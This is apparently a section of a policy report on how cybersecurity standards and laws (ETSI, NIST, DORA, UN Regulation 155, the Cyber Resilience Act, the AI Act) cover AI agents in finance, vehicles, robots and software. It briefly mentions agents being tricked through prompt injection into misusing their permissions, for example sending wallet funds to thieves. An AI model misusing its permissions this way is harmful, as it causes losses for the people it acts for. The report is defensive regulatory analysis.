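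### Which standards are final

ETSI, a European standards body, adopted *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) on 8 December 2025 and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw conflicting standards. Its 13 principles cover an AI system from design to the disposal of old models and data. They include tracking assets, securing suppliers, documenting prompts and monitoring behaviour. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* traces the standard partly to a British government code of practice. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

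The US standards agency, NIST, has finished less. It completed its catalogue of attacks in March 2025, but a catalogue doesn't specify which controls an operator should use. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies NIST's general security framework to AI, but it was a preliminary draft, and NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page still listed its status as "Reviewing Comments" in November 2026. The related document that NIST finalised in 2026 was a workshop summary (Megas, Patrick and Snyder, 2026).

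NIST is also adapting SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, to AI. As of October 2026, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* listed only a concept paper and a discussion draft on predictive AI. Overlays for single agents and groups of agents were still proposals. The new name follows an executive order that told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so a search for the old name may miss the latest version.

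### Financial firms

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, investment firms and licensed crypto companies. It covers their computer systems in general, so a firm has the same duties for an AI agent as for a payments database. It has to list its systems, limit access to them, test them and plan for recovery. It also has to keep a register of its technology contracts and have a way to leave suppliers that support critical functions.

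European financial regulators have issued guidance on managing the risks of advanced AI models under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), according to an article on Mondaq, a legal news service. The act also lets EU authorities supervise critical technology suppliers directly. Their first list of these suppliers, from November 2025, had 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Many financial firms use OpenAI's models, so the list may not yet reflect which suppliers they depend on.

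DORA also produces some of the best official data on incidents. Firms reported 3,383 major incidents in 2025, or 0.18 per firm, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESAs issue first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents* (2026). Solutions Magazine's *Of the 3,383 incidents recorded in 2025, cybersecurity accounted for only 10%* (2026) gives a share equal to about 340 incidents. Nearly a third of all incidents began with a failure at a third party, as A&O Shearman's *ESAs 2025 report on major ICT-related incidents* notes.

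CNMV's *Report on major ICT-related incidents in the EU financial sector 2025* (2026), a summary by Spain's markets regulator, cites the low number of cybersecurity incidents as a sign that existing measures are effective. They may be, but the number would also be low if few attackers had tried or firms had missed some attacks. The summary also mentions that reporting practices differ between countries. The headline figures don't separate out incidents that involved AI, so they can't show whether DORA protects AI agents in particular.

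### Cars, drones and robots

In the EU and other places that apply UN Regulation 155, a carmaker can't get approval for a new type of car without a certified system for managing cyber risk. The carmaker has to assess the risks of each type, manage risks from suppliers, test its protections and watch for attacks on cars already on the road. The EU has applied the regulation to all new cars since July 2024. ISO/SAE 21434, an international engineering standard, describes how to do much of this work, but it is not a law.

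The regulation lists false satellite navigation messages among its threats, but it deals mostly with hacked connections and tampered software and offers less help with a printed pattern at the roadside. It places its duties on the manufacturer. A robotaxi company that buys approved cars and adds its own remote-control centre may create weaknesses that the original approval did not cover.

The US doesn't apply the UN regulation, and its federal advice on vehicle cybersecurity is voluntary. California has required companies that deploy driverless cars to certify that the cars can detect and respond to cyberattacks and false commands in line with industry practice. California's requirement relies more on the company's own word than the UN system does.

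From 20 January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation will require robots' control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. The Bluetooth flaw in Unitree's robots, which let a stranger nearby take full control, looks like a clear example of what the regulation should prevent.

### Software and connected products

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU, including coding tools and many robots. Cars and some aircraft have their own rules. Open-source software that nobody sells is largely exempt. A service that runs only in the cloud may also fall outside the act.

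The reporting duties in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act began on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, and send a fuller report within 72 hours. The same deadlines apply to severe incidents, including those that put malicious code on users' computers. The backdoored extension in Cursor's marketplace seems to be that kind of incident, and it came seven weeks after the duties began. According to Mondaq, penalties can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover.

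The act's other main duties start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to assess risks, check the components they use, keep a list of them, and fix flaws throughout a support period that normally lasts at least five years. Google left a known flaw in its coding agent Gemini CLI because it planned to retire the product, and the act could make it harder for companies to do that. The component list may also help customers quickly find out whether they have a compromised package. CISA, the Australian centre and others updated their guidance on such lists in July 2026.

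### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act is the only one of these laws to name attacks on models. It requires high-risk AI systems to have suitable protection against data poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidential information. Providers must also keep technical documentation, build in logging and allow human oversight. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI that forms part of regulated products.

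The delay matters less for the three fields than it seems to. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing a person's creditworthiness, but not trading, paying bills or writing software, so a trading agent could control a large sum without counting as high-risk. Separate safety laws cover cars, and the EU can update them to reflect the act.

Since August 2025, the EU has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to adequately protect the model and the machines it runs on. This is the closest the EU has come to a law against careless storage of model weights. It doesn't require confidential computing or any other specific technology.

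### Which rules require which practice

| Practice | Financial firms (DORA) | Cars (UN Regulation 155) | Software and connected products (Cyber Resilience Act, mostly from December 2027) | High-risk AI (AI Act, from December 2027 or August 2028) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | List of systems and register of suppliers | Risk assessment for each vehicle type | List of software components | Technical documentation | Agents that customers connect to their own accounts |
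| Access limits | Only the access each role needs | Protection against unauthorised access | Protection against unauthorised access | Resistance to tampering by outsiders | Spending caps for consumers' wallet agents |
| Supplier checks | Contracts, monitoring and exit plans | Management of suppliers' risks | Checks on outside components | Written agreements with suppliers | Consumers, who can't inspect a model vendor |
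| Testing | Yearly for critical systems, with simulated attacks every three years at selected firms | Before approval | Regular security tests | Before sale | Adaptive prompt injection tests |
| Logging | Yes | Data for investigating attacks | Record of security-related activity | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months | Records of what text led an agent to pay |
| Incident reporting | Within 4 hours of rating an incident as major, and 24 hours of noticing it | At least yearly | Within 24 and 72 hours, since September 2026 | Usually within 15 days | Thefts from wallets that no firm manages |
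| Recovery | Backups and tested recovery plans | Timely response to attacks | Security updates | Back-up or fail-safe plans are one option | Crypto payments that nobody can reverse |

Legal coverage has its widest gap in consumer wallet agents. In the EU, DORA covers a licensed exchange that holds someone's coins, but it doesn't cover a person who runs an agent with his own keys, because no financial firm is responsible for that wallet. The Cyber Resilience Act may require the agent's maker to fix flaws, but it doesn't require a spending cap or a list of approved recipients.

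### Compliance and who pays

Evidence on compliance is limited. Gekker and colleagues cite a 2025 World Economic Forum survey in which 37% of organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before using them. That figure doesn't measure how good the assessments were. Gekker and colleagues also warn that companies may improve whatever an auditor measures without becoming much safer, and that reliable tests don't yet exist for many attacks on AI.

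In 2013 Knight Capital paid $12 million to settle SEC charges over the trading failure described earlier. The SEC said the firm had broken a rule requiring brokers to have controls that stop erroneous or excessively large orders. The rule applies whatever caused the bad orders, so a broker couldn't avoid it by blaming a hijacked model.

Victims' rights depend heavily on what they lose. A new EU Product Liability Directive covers software in products sold from 9 December 2026. Someone injured by a defective robot can claim from its manufacturer, and the manufacturer can't use the fact that a hacker exploited the defect to reduce the claim. The directive covers injury, damaged property and destroyed data, but not purely financial losses, so a person whose wallet agent sends his savings to a thief would need another legal route.

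In the EU, banks usually have to refund ordinary bank payments that the customer didn't authorise. The rule is less clear when the customer let an AI agent make payments and an attacker then chose the recipient. The customer could argue that he never authorised that payment, while the bank could argue that he authorised the agent. There seems to be no leading court decision on this yet.

Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) advises companies to keep records showing how they reduced the risks of AI agents, because the firm expects compliance demands to grow. Voluntary guidance can matter in court as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

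### Whether AI agents need rules of their own

The agencies that issued the May guidance want organisations to manage AI within their existing security programmes. An agent runs on ordinary computers and uses ordinary passwords, so the people who already manage passwords should manage the agent's too. The Cline and Cursor cases support this view, because both depended on badly handled credentials. A separate AI rulebook could distract from such basic failures. General rules are also already in force, whereas NIST's controls for agents are still proposals and the EU has postponed its duties for high-risk AI.

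The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, similarly says that companies using agents can draw on established controls such as sandboxes, least privilege and logs. It leaves the unfinished work on defending against prompt injection mainly to the developers.

The best argument for new rules is that older ones are based on the assumption that a program with valid permission will do what its owner wants, whereas a language model can be tricked into misusing its permissions (the "confused deputy" problem). A company could therefore meet every general duty on access and still lose money. ETSI (2026) calls AI a distinct cybersecurity challenge for related reasons. The agencies concede that standards for AI agents are immature and that controls designed for people don't always suit agents.

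The two views are fairly easy to combine for banks and carmakers. Regulators could keep existing duties and spell out what they mean for agents. For example, a test of an agent would have to include an adaptive attack, and a large payment would have to be approved outside the model. Regulators could also ask firms to record in every incident report whether the attacker manipulated an AI system.

This approach doesn't work for a consumer who runs a wallet agent alone, because there is no regulated firm whose duties a rule could define. A rule would have to apply to the software's maker instead, and the obvious first requirement would be a low default spending limit. Users could raise the limit, and some would do so carelessly, but attackers could no longer count on finding thousands of wallets without one.
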